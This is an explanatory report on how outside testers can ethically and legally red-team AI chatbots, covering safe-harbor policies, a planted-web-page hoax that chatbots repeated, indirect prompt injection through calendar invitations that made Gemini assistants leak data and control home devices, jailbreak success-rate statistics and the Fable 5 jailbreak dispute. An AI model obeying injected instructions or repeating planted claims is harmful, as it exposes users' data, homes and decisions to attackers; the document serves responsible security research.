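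The table gives their results on legal protection and enforcement as of early 2024.

| Developer | Promise to outside testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons for blocking a request | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, plus some research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | In general terms | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
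| Inflection | None | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its own discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Stress testing allowed, without a legal promise | No | No | No |

None of the seven companies gave comprehensive protection. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester was acting in good faith, so a company embarrassed by a demonstration would also judge the person who staged it. OpenAI's promise was the broadest. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI had added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but the scope remained unclear. The researchers emailed OpenAI to ask which research its usage policy exempted and received no reply.

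Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. One is a legal safe harbor, in which the company agrees not to sue a tester who follows its disclosure rules. The company treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under Section 1201 and waives the terms of service that would forbid the test. This would not protect the tester from criminal charges, for example over images that are illegal to generate in some countries, so Longpre and colleagues also wanted governments to issue guidance or pass laws.

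A technical safe harbor is a company's promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers' accounts, to let researchers appeal and to restore accounts closed by mistake. Researchers with only this promise might still be sued. A legal safe harbor addresses lawsuits, but without the technical one, researchers can still lose access halfway through a study.

In return, testers would stay within the systems the company had opened to testing, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also avoid disrupting services and stop testing if they came across other people's data. Most of the viral posts of 2022 to 2024 would not meet these conditions, because the people who posted them are not known to have reported anything first.

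### What the developers have changed since

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for these protections. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to policymakers that June in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. The letter had little effect on the companies at first. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

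Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have done more to invite reports of misbehavior that is not a conventional security flaw. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose meaningful abuse or safety risks, even if they would not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). This fills part of the gap that Longpre and colleagues identified, though an invitation to report does not by itself protect a researcher's account or rule out a lawsuit. OpenAI also runs a network of outside red-teamers, but it selects the members and commissions their work, so they are closer to contracted testers than to independent researchers.

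Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a tester can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted applicants get free access to a version of the latest model with its current classifiers, which they may use only for authorized attacks. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell others that they take part, but they need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. This secrecy is easy to defend when the subject is biological weapons, but it makes the program of little use to someone who wants permission for a public demonstration.

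Anthropic has a separate disclosure policy for security flaws in its information systems. According to a January 2026 CyberScoop report, testers should do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists and should not reveal it without notice from the company. Anthropic also said that it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. This policy restricts publication less than the jailbreak program does, but a jailbreak of the model is a different kind of flaw from those it covers.

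### HackerOne's safe harbor, clause by clause

A small deployer is unlikely to write its own rules for AI research, so a standard text could help. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) offered its customers the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that supplements its 2022 Gold Standard Safe Harbor for conventional security research.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* begins with the adopting company declaring that good-faith AI research is authorized. This is the most useful sentence for a tester, because computer-misuse laws depend on authorization. The promises that follow apply only to research on an AI system the company owns or controls, and only if the tester reports it while the company's program is active, so they don't protect somebody who posts a screenshot and never contacts the company.

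The company then exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage rules that would interfere with it. The statement does not define that phrase. The company also promises not to sue or report the tester, even for bypassing technical protections, which addresses the risk under Section 1201.

If someone else sues the tester, the company promises to say that the tester acted in good faith, provided the tester asks and the company has the information. The statement may help the tester in court, but it does not stop the lawsuit.

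The definition of good faith resembles the Justice Department's but is broader. It covers a potential flaw, a vulnerability or an "unintended outcome", so a tester who gets a chatbot to give racist answers can qualify. The tester must try to avoid harming individuals or the public, and must use the findings mainly to improve the safety or security of the system or its users. Bad faith may include withholding findings until the company pays, causing needless damage, taking sensitive data or copying the system to build a competitor.

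IBM (2025) limits its safe harbor to security flaws and requires testers to avoid harming IBM as well as the public. A lawyer could argue that an embarrassing demonstration harms IBM. HackerOne's definition discourages unnecessary damage to systems but does not mention harm to the company that adopts it.

HackerOne's text is mostly a legal safe harbor. Its waiver of terms removes the usual ground for a ban, but the company does not promise to keep a tester's account open or restore it. If an automated system closes the account, the tester has no agreed right of appeal.

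*Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's guide for its customers and researchers, advises that neither side should decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that a company should not withdraw protection afterwards. That is better for testers than the discretion Meta and Anthropic reserved in 2024. But the advice is not in the safe harbor statement itself, and the guide names no arbitrator and only gives the two sides "best practices and standards" to consult.

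It is unclear which companies have adopted the AI text. HackerOne's announcement listed customers including Anthropic and General Motors but did not identify any of them as adopters. Adopters display a badge on their HackerOne page, so a tester can check one company at a time. Companies must choose the AI text, whereas the Gold Standard applies to new programs by default.

Even the older text is missing from many programs. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in 171 of the 590 programs visible to a researcher's account, or 29 percent, and did not count the AI version. These figures are a rough guide, because pwnkit makes an automated testing tool and keeps its detailed data private. The audit classified 131 programs as banning automated tools and only two as explicitly allowing them. Such bans matter for chatbots because a tester may need to repeat an attack hundreds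 of times to measure how often it works.

More companies are asking for AI tests. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that the number of programs with AI systems in scope had doubled in two years. She did not say how many of those companies had adopted the AI safe harbor.

### Whether bad actors could claim good faith

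Longpre and colleagues argued that a safe harbor would not protect criminals who call themselves researchers, because protection depends on what a person did, which a court or company can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to steal data would have broken the rules and so would not be protected.

This argument is convincing for lawsuits. A company gives up very little by promising not to sue people who reported a flaw and harmed nobody, and it can still sue everyone else. Criminals who never expected to face a lawsuit gain almost nothing from the promise.

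Account bans are a harder problem because a company has to act before it knows who is asking. If someone is extracting instructions for a weapon, a hearing a month later is too late to stop them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty and suggested that researchers register their plans in advance, with their institution, topics and timetable. The company could check a suspicious account against the registrations and suspend it if it had none, and an independent reviewer could hear appeals. Another option was to let universities and other trusted organizations approve researchers and take responsibility for misuse under their access keys.

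Either arrangement would stop most impostors, but it would also favor people backed by an institution. Chris White, who was shopping for a car, would not have registered a research plan before typing into the Watsonville chatbot. A company could reasonably keep strict controls on dangerous subjects but promise not to ban people for harmless tests, since an impostor gains nothing from getting a shop's chatbot to write poetry. Longpre and colleagues themselves asked for more evidence on how safe harbors affect misuse.

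### Whose permission a shop's chatbot requires

Suppose a tester wants to show that an online shop's chatbot will promise discounts the shop does not offer. The shop deploys the chatbot, and another company developed the model.

The tester first needs the shop's permission, because the website belongs to the shop and the test will break the shop's rules. If the shop has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor, the tester should check that the shop's program includes the chatbot, because adopting the safe harbor does not change which systems are open to testing. A company may accept security reports but exclude reports of chatbot manipulation. GitLab (2026), which makes a platform for software developers, excludes prompt injection from its bounty unless the injection leads to further harm. Under a similar rule, a false discount offered by the chatbot might not qualify.

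If the chatbot is in scope and the tester reports the result, the shop has promised not to sue and has waived the terms that would forbid the test. It cannot do either on the developer's behalf. Companies that adopt HackerOne's statement acknowledge that they cannot authorize research on other companies' AI systems and that those companies are not party to the promise.

Whether the developer's permission matters depends mostly on what the tester tries to make the chatbot do. A chatbot that offers an unauthorized discount breaks the shop's instructions but probably none of the developer's safeguards. A tester who tries to get help with a cyberattack from the same chatbot is testing the developer's model, so the shop's consent is no longer enough. The tester may never have accepted the developer's terms, but the shop has, and the requests go through the shop's account. The developer could respond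 by suspending that account, and the shop would lose its chatbot because of the test.

A developer's own testing program may not cover a chatbot that another company runs on its model. Anthropic, for instance, authorizes accepted participants to attack the version of the model it gives them, not a shop's chatbot running on Claude. A tester who wants to attack the model should therefore ask the developer directly or use an account and program the developer has approved. For the discount test, the tester can avoid the problem by doing nothing the developer prohibits.

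Many shops rent their chatbot from a vendor, as the Watsonville dealer did from Fullpath, so it is debatable whether the shop "controls" the system as HackerOne's statement uses the word. The tester should get written permission from both the shop and the vendor, naming the chatbot and the planned test, because either could object.

The report creates a further risk, because the shop may forward it to the vendor or developer, who hasn't promised not to take legal action. In its own bounty program, the software hosting company GitHub passes on the substance of a report only after it has notified the researcher and the other company has committed not to take legal action against the researcher. It shares the researcher's identity only with written permission. A tester can ask a shop to agree to the same terms before sending the report.

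## Designing a demonstration that harms no one

A tester who has permission can still hurt somebody, so the demonstration needs planning. The tester must choose a target, decide whose accounts and data to use, and find a harmless result that can stand in for a harmful one. They should also work out who else might run into that result, when to stop and what to remove afterwards. Thomas Germain of the BBC and a team of security researchers in Israel both manipulated Google's AI products, but they made almost opposite choices about whom to expose.

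### The hot-dog-eating champion

Germain, a technology reporter, got a tip in early 2026 from Lily Ray, who advises companies on how to appear in search results. She told him that people were changing chatbots' answers just by publishing articles on their own websites, and that the practice was widespread. He decided to test whether it was that easy.

Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quoted Germain's account of spending 20 minutes writing a made-up article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Germain claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby in his profession and based the ranking on a nonexistent 2026 championship in South Dakota. He put himself first, followed by some invented reporters and some real ones who had given him permission. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best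 Anything* gave his winning total as 7.5 hot dogs.

Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, were repeating it too. The chatbots had searched the web, found a page on the subject and summarized it. Schneier's title refers to training data, but developers do not retrain models overnight.

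Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo left open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the page, so this result is weak evidence that Claude resists planted content in general. The other chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take the article more seriously.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said he had decided against calling himself the best technology reporter because that was "maybe not ethical", and had looked for something dumber. He also hoped a silly claim would draw readers to a serious problem, which was that companies were using the same trick on questions about health and money. Gizmodo listed some of his examples, including a brand of cannabis gummies that AI answers described as free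 from side effects. Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

### An attack on the researchers' own accounts

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini-based assistants, which can read a user's email and calendar, open apps on a phone and control devices in the home. The three researchers worked at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and SafeBreach, a security company. They used indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in ordinary calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The instructions took effect later, for example when the user asked about the day's meetings.

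The researchers acted as both attacker and victim, running every experiment on their own Gemini accounts so that the consequences would stay within their own digital and physical surroundings. The assistant deleted calendar events, sent private information to an outside server and started a video call that showed the user to the attacker. It also switched on a boiler and opened an apartment's windows.

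Nassi and colleagues described 14 threats and reported that 73 percent were high risk or worse, although they rated only ten of the 14 that way in their list, or 71 percent. They also estimated that a combination of defenses would reduce every threat to medium risk or lower. That estimate depends on assumptions about how much skill, equipment and time an attacker would then need.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defenses. Google later said it had added confirmation steps before sensitive actions, classifiers that look for injected instructions, and stricter handling of links. It had validated these measures through internal testing, which outsiders cannot check. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", even though the researchers had filmed them working on its products. But Andy Wen, a Google manager,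 said the findings had "directly accelerated" the company's defenses, according to ChannelNews' *Gemini AI Hijacked via Google Calendar in Smart Home Attack*.

### Choosing the target, accounts and data

A tester should choose the least exposed target that can still prove the claim. Nassi and colleagues wanted to show that Google's assistants obeyed instructions hidden in a user's messages. They attacked the assistant in their own accounts, which let them test the same product Google offered to the public without involving another customer.

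Germain had fewer options. He wanted to know whether a page on an obscure website would reach the public through a chatbot, so he had to put the page where the chatbot's search could find it. Giving the article to a private chatbot he had built would not have shown whether Google or ChatGPT would pick it up. The best he could do was choose a subject that almost nobody would ask about. He seems to have managed this, since Gizmodo found that search interest in the topic was flat in Google's data.

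An attack on an account is safer to demonstrate on a new account filled with invented messages than on the tester's everyday one. A personal mailbox contains messages from friends, doctors and colleagues who never agreed to a test, and an attack that copies the mailbox to another server copies their messages too. The same applies to files others have shared with the tester.

Testers can also use invented data with a shop's chatbot. A tester who suspects that the chatbot reveals other customers' orders can open two accounts, place a small order through one and ask about it from the other. If the chatbot gives the details, the tester has shown the flaw without exposing anyone else's data. Guessing order numbers until a stranger's address appears would also show the flaw, but it would violate the stranger's privacy.

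### A harmless result in place of a harmful one

A demonstration should produce a result that depends on the same failure as the harmful result it stands in for, but leaves nobody worse off. Germain's false ranking about hot dogs stood in for false claims about medicines and investments, because in each case a chatbot repeats what an interested party has written about itself.

But his subject was also unusually easy. Hardly anyone else had written about journalists eating hot dogs, so his page had little competition. A chatbot that relies on a single page when it finds no others may be harder to mislead about retirement accounts, where it can find thousands.

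Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider accidentally tested this limit. She published her own article ranking herself first in a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain attributed this to his BBC article and several blog posts, which now supported his page. If he was right, a single new page was no longer enough to change the chatbot's answer once other sites had covered the subject.

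Germain closed part of this gap by looking for cases in which companies had already influenced answers on serious subjects. His hoax showed how little work the trick took. He could point to the cannabis gummies as evidence that it mattered beyond hot dogs, so he didn't need to plant a false medical claim. Other testers can also avoid causing new harm by using real examples when they can find them.

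Nassi and colleagues relied less on stand-ins and let the assistant open real windows. They rated this a severe danger in a victim's home because a burglar could climb in, but it is nearly harmless when the person who triggers it is in the apartment and can close the windows.

The researchers used a stand-in for phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away passwords or card details. The assistant recommended a crowdfunding project and linked to it, and the researchers argued that an attacker could have it link to a fake login page in the same way. The demonstration showed that an outsider could choose the link, but not how many people would have typed in a password, which the researchers could not have measured without deceiving somebody.

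Stand-ins work less well for jailbreaks, because developers guard some subjects more heavily than others. A chatbot that writes a rude poem against its instructions may still refuse to help with a cyberattack. To test the stronger safeguard, a tester has to ask for something it blocks. The safest choice is a request whose answer is already in textbooks, which can show a real failure without giving anyone a new capability.

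### People who never agreed to take part

The real journalists in Germain's ranking had agreed to appear in it, but anyone who asked Google or ChatGPT about hot-dog-eating reporters that month could have received a false answer without having agreed to the test or seeing any sign of it. Germain could not have warned these people without risking the test, because a chatbot might have read the warning too.

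This deception was defensible because few people were likely to ask the question and little depended on the answer. Neither would have been true if he had ranked the best tax advisers. Even claiming to be "the best tech reporter" would have been worse, since somebody might have trusted or hired him because of it.

Germain was less careful in his other hoax, an article he published about traffic officers who were good at hula-hooping. It named invented officers and the police departments they supposedly worked for. When Scientific American host Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for the subject during their interview, Google's AI Overview named a sergeant in Portland and an officer in Miami. Both had fairly ordinary names, so a real officer who shares one of them could face puzzling questions. Germain could not have asked for that person's consent because he did not know whether such a person existed,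 but he could have avoided the problem by using a made-up town.

A tester also cannot control whom a chatbot will name next. When Gizmodo later asked ChatGPT for the best hot-dog-eating technology reporter, the chatbot left Germain out and listed champions it presented as hypothetical, with the well-known journalist Kara Swisher first.

Consent was a far bigger problem in an earlier case from software security. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches, or proposed changes, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They wanted to expose weaknesses in how the developers review patches. They used false identities, according to the Linux Foundation's advisory board, whose timeline Cook (2021) quoted on the developers' mailing list.

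The patches that University of Minnesota researchers submitted to Linux harmed no users. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university's computer science department counted four patches, one of which was actually valid, and said that none had got past review. TechRadar reported in *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* that the advisory board also found that none of the flawed code had reached the main version of Linux.

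The reviewers were the ones who suffered. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a December 2020 letter, Sarah Jamie Lewis and other security specialists complained that the study had experimented on the developers as human subjects. One of the people behind the complaint later commented under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that any harm, including wasted time, from an experiment without consent is unethical.

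Another reader objected that comparing a few bad patches to medical experiments trivialized real abuses, and he pointed out that his employer regularly sent staff fake phishing emails to see who would click. He had a point about scale. But as somebody replied, a senior person at the company would have approved the phishing test, whereas nobody had approved the patches on behalf of the Linux developers.

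That reply suggests a way to get consent without ruining a test. Someone with authority over the system can approve the test without telling the people who run the system day to day. A shop's manager, for example, could approve a test of its chatbot without telling the support staff who take over when the chatbot fails. Without such approval, the tester should end the test before a conversation reaches an employee, so that no employee spends time helping a fake customer.

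The 2015 Jeep takeover raised the same issue with much higher stakes, because the other drivers on the highway had not agreed to take part and could have died. Miller and Valasek could have shown the same weakness on a closed track, but Valasek defended using the highway by citing the lack of interest in the earlier *60 Minutes* demonstration.

He may have been right about the audience, but that single comparison doesn't prove that the highway made the difference, because the two demonstrations also had different reporters and appeared in different media. The Gemini study offers some evidence against him. Nassi and colleagues cited the Jeep attack as the kind of wake-up call they hoped to provide, yet they kept their own experiments at home. A video of an apartment window opening on its own was apparently dramatic enough, since they still got coverage in *Wired* and a place at Black Hat,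 a major security conference, as Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reported.

### When to stop

A tester who decides in advance when to stop is less likely to continue just because the results are entertaining. The obvious time to stop is when the evidence supports the claim. Other reasons to stop are that a stranger's data appears, an employee who doesn't know about the test becomes involved, or there is any sign that the effect is spreading beyond the accounts in the plan.

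Nassi and colleagues sensibly stopped short of demonstrating their most dangerous threat, a computer worm. A worm sends itself from each victim to that victim's contacts, so nobody can confine a released one to people who have agreed to receive it. The researchers showed that their attack could take data out of a mailbox, then described how an attacker might extend it into a worm. Readers have to accept that last step as an argument rather than an observation, but this is a small drawback compared with releasing a worm.

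Germain continued his test longer than he needed to. He already had his main result by the time some chatbots were noting that his article might be a joke. That caveat was an ordinary user's only protection against the false answer, and the line he added denying that the article was satire seems to have weakened it. He did learn something from the change, which suggested that an unsupported denial on the same page could override a chatbot's doubts. The extra risk was tiny because the subject was so silly, but when users might act on the answer, a tester should treat such a caveat as a reason to stop.

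The hula-hooping article is harder to justify. It helped show that the hot-dog result was not a fluke, but Germain could have got the same evidence by leaving the page up for only a day.

### Cleaning up afterwards

Cleaning up after an attack on one's own account is fairly simple. The tester saves the evidence, deletes the planted invitations and emails, clears anything the assistant has stored in its long-term memory and erases the copied data from the outside server. The memory is easy to overlook, and Nassi and colleagues warned that instructions stored there can affect later conversations.

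False material on the open web is much harder to remove. By Germain's account, the BBC article that exposed his hoax also helped keep him at the top of the ranking, because it repeated the claim in order to deny it. Deleting the original page would have left the claim in the article. A better method is to keep the page at the same address but replace its text with a short statement that the ranking was invented for a test, so that a chatbot that retrieves the page gets the correction. The tester should set a date for the replacement before publishing the page.

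Germain seems to have left much of this work to the companies. When Gizmodo checked, Google's AI Overview said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. After some prodding, it described a misinformation case involving a journalist it would not name. When pressed, ChatGPT mentioned Germain's title but called it fake and linked to his original post. The companies may have corrected these answers, or the chatbots may have found the many articles explaining the joke. The hula-hooping officers still appeared in Google's answers at the time of the Scientific American interview.

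Google also changed its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in search, so a repeat of Germain's test might itself count as spam. Corbeels (2026), in *Google AI Spam Policy*, dated the update to May 2026 and reported that it covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cited a Cornell Tech paper on why Google would struggle to enforce such a rule at the source.

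Google said the update clarified what it had been doing for some time. Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian report on Germain's follow-up investigation, presented evidence that Google and other companies were working harder on the problem, but that people were still using the same technique.

Lily Ray, who had given Germain the original tip, found that by October 2026 AI Overviews were making 38 percent fewer citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Of the AI answers that did cite such a list, 83 percent left out the company that had written it. Ray runs a consultancy in this field, so she has an interest in the subject, and most of the citations remained after the cut.

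The Linux case shows how large a clean-up can become when outsiders have to do it. In April 2021, University of Minnesota researchers submitted another group of patches. The university said they had done so in good faith, although the patches were of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the kernel, then banned the whole university from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. He also asked for a review of all past contributions from its members. The advisory board's report thanked 85 developers for helping with the review, according to a comment on LWN.

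Four patches had therefore created work for 85 people, mostly because nobody could be sure there were only four. The researchers could have limited the damage by giving the developers a complete list of what they had sent, and from which addresses, as soon as the test ended. Chatbot testers should keep a similar list of every page, account and message, and send it to the company with their report.

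The university apologized for the extra work, and the researchers withdrew their paper from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had already accepted it. In a statement, the program committee of IEEE S&P (2021) discussed the paper's ethical problems as well as its technical content. The organizers then announced an ethical review board for the 2022 conference. An ethics review is most useful before the experiment, when the researchers can still change the design.

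### Protecting the tester

The person running the test can be harmed too. In one of the Gemini experiments, the assistant read out an abusive message that included a false medical diagnosis and told the user to die. The researchers put a warning before this part of their paper and masked some letters in the worst words. They rated the possible effect on a victim's mental health as significant, even though the victim would hear it only briefly.

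Nassi and colleagues had written that message themselves, so they knew what to expect. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will produce hateful or violent material can't know what each answer will contain, and may have to read hundreds of answers to measure how often the safeguards fail. Testers can't always substitute milder material. In Nassi and colleagues' demonstration, a harmless sentence would have shown that an outsider could control the assistant's speech, but not that the assistant would deliver abuse.

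Testers can still reduce how much they see. Software can sort the answers first, so a person reads only a sample and the doubtful cases. Shorter sessions help, as does sharing the work with a colleague who has agreed to it. Tests of image generators, such as those by the security firm Mindgard, call for more caution because a viewer takes in a picture before deciding whether to look. Small, blurred or black-and-white versions are often enough to judge whether a safeguard has failed. Some images are illegal even to create, and testers should leave those out of the plan.

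Anyone who reviews the output should know what kind of material to expect and be able to stop without giving a reason. This matters most for students and junior employees, who may find it hard to refuse a task from the person who grades or pays them. The project leader can make refusal easier by asking for volunteers and having other work ready for those who decline.

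## Checking the result and rating its severity

A test usually leaves the tester with a screenshot of a chatbot giving an answer it should have withheld. The screenshot can be enough to attract public attention, but a company deciding whether to take a product offline also needs to know how often the trick works, whether the answer is correct and whether it was already available elsewhere. In June 2026, a dispute over such questions kept Anthropic's newest public model offline for almost three weeks.

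### What a screenshot leaves out

Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before capturing it, so a screenshot alone does not prove that the conversation took place. A video of the whole session is harder to fake, and so is a link to the conversation on the company's own site, if the chatbot offers one. The best check is for somebody else to repeat the test from another account. The Autopian tried something close to this after the Watsonville episode and did not get the same results, but Fullpath may have changed its chatbots by then, so this did not show that the original posts were fake.

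The tester should also record which model answered, since it isn't always the one named on the product. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system passes it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies the user, but a cropped screenshot can omit the notice. Developers also update models and classifiers without renaming the product, so the tester should record the date and time too. Someone testing a shop's chatbot often can't identify the model, and in that case should say so instead of guessing.

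A good record can be very simple. On the evening Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, Willison (2026) published the log of a short program that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The log includes the model's exact name, the number and time of each attempt, and the reply. Attempt 36 succeeded, but attempt 37, at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, returned an error message with instructions for users to switch to Opus 4.8.

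A record of a jailbreak test needs the same details and the whole conversation, because earlier messages can affect a later answer. The tester can keep this record private while deciding how much to publish.

### Counting the attempts

A language model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. Kumari makes the same point, citing Microsoft. A screenshot of a successful attempt leaves out any attempts that failed.

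If a prompt gets past a chatbot's safeguards 2 percent of the time, the chance that 100 attempts in a row fail is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 0.13. Someone who tries 100 times therefore has an 87 percent chance of at least one success, and the chance passes 50 percent by the 35th attempt. Similarly, if 1,000 people try the prompt once each, about 20 will have a screenshot to post, and few of the other 980 will report that the prompt failed.

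The severity of a 2 percent success rate depends on what the attacker gets from a success. Someone who wants one dangerous answer can write a program to ask 100 times, so a low rate offers little protection unless the developer notices the repeated requests and closes the account. But if a delivery company's chatbot swears at one in 50 of the customers who try to make it swear, the problem is minor.

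Testers also need to count failures, because a prompt that fails 100 times in a row may still work occasionally. A prompt with a true success rate of 3 percent would fail 100 times in a row about 5 percent of the time, and 5 percent is the usual statistical cutoff for ruling a rate out. True rates of up to about 3 percent therefore remain plausible.

When every attempt fails, statisticians can estimate the highest plausible success rate by dividing three by the number of attempts, a shortcut called the rule of three. It takes about 300 failed attempts to rule out a rate above 1 percent, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1 percent. A company's report that it could not reproduce a jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A single success in ten attempts also leaves the true rate uncertain, anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

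These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that none affects the next. Neither is true if the tester keeps arguing with the chatbot in one long conversation. The figures also don't apply to someone who tries 100 different prompts and finds one that works. To learn that prompt's success rate, the tester has to run it many more times, each time in a new conversation.

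Published rates can also measure different things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a safeguard breaks in a single attempt. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, counts an attack as a universal jailbreak when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

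### Checking the answer against other sources

An answer that looks dangerous may be wrong, and a layperson cannot tell a method that works from one that only sounds right, so an expert in the subject has to check it. If the answer is computer code, the tester can run it on an isolated machine against a copy of the software it is meant to attack. If it concerns weapons or drugs, nobody should test it, and the tester has to rely on an expert's reading.

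0DIN, which pays outside researchers for reports of AI weaknesses, automates part of this work. One test in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* measures how closely the wording of a chatbot's answer matches the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. This is easy to verify and harmless to run. Other tests check for details that real instructions for making a dangerous substance would contain, and give no credit for ingredients that the model mentions only while refusing. Such software can still give a high score to an answer with the right ingredients but an unworkable method.

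Almost any tester can check a result by making the same request without the manipulation. If the chatbot still answers, the manipulative prompt did not bypass any safeguard. For planted content, the tester can ask the question before the false page goes online and compare the answers.

The other comparison is to look for the same answer through a web search or a weaker model, which shows whether the jailbreak gives an attacker anything new. A safeguard can fail without making an attacker more capable, and much of the argument over Fable 5 came from people treating the two as the same thing.

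### Pliny's claim about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

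Shortly after Fable 5's release, a pseudonymous hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* described the method only as sophisticated prompting with multiple agents. Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and posted several screenshots. Pliny also released the model's supposed system prompt, the hidden instructions that set its behavior.

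Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. After examining Pliny's examples, the company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which does not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. It added that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had got past those safeguards to produce dangerous material.

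Only Anthropic could check its records to see which model had answered, so outsiders have to take its word for that. The claim that the information was already public is easier to test, because anyone with the screenshots could search for what they show. SecurityWeek's article cites no independent expert who did so.

The disagreement was partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic reserved the word for a technique that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Under the more common definition, talking a model out of its trained refusals is enough. Pliny may therefore have jailbroken Fable 5 in the common sense without obtaining anything dangerous.

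### Amazon's report and the export controls

The US government got involved because of a separate finding by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and to write code exploiting one of them. Kahn reported that their technique amounted to asking the model, in three ordinary words, to repair some code.

Accounts differ on how the report reached the White House. Fortune (2026), citing two people familiar with Amazon, reported that the company promptly notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding on June 11 during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else.

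Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the contact sound more deliberate. Unnamed sources said that Amazon had called officials that night to share its report, and that at least five other companies had also called senior officials by the next morning. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

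On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Both sides say the government asked before it issued an order, and their accounts differ mainly on how much it explained.

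The US government order barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from both models, and the company responded by cutting off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, and it described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as minor and previously known. It said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match what the report showed. It also argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

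Moussouris, who had reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She said the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

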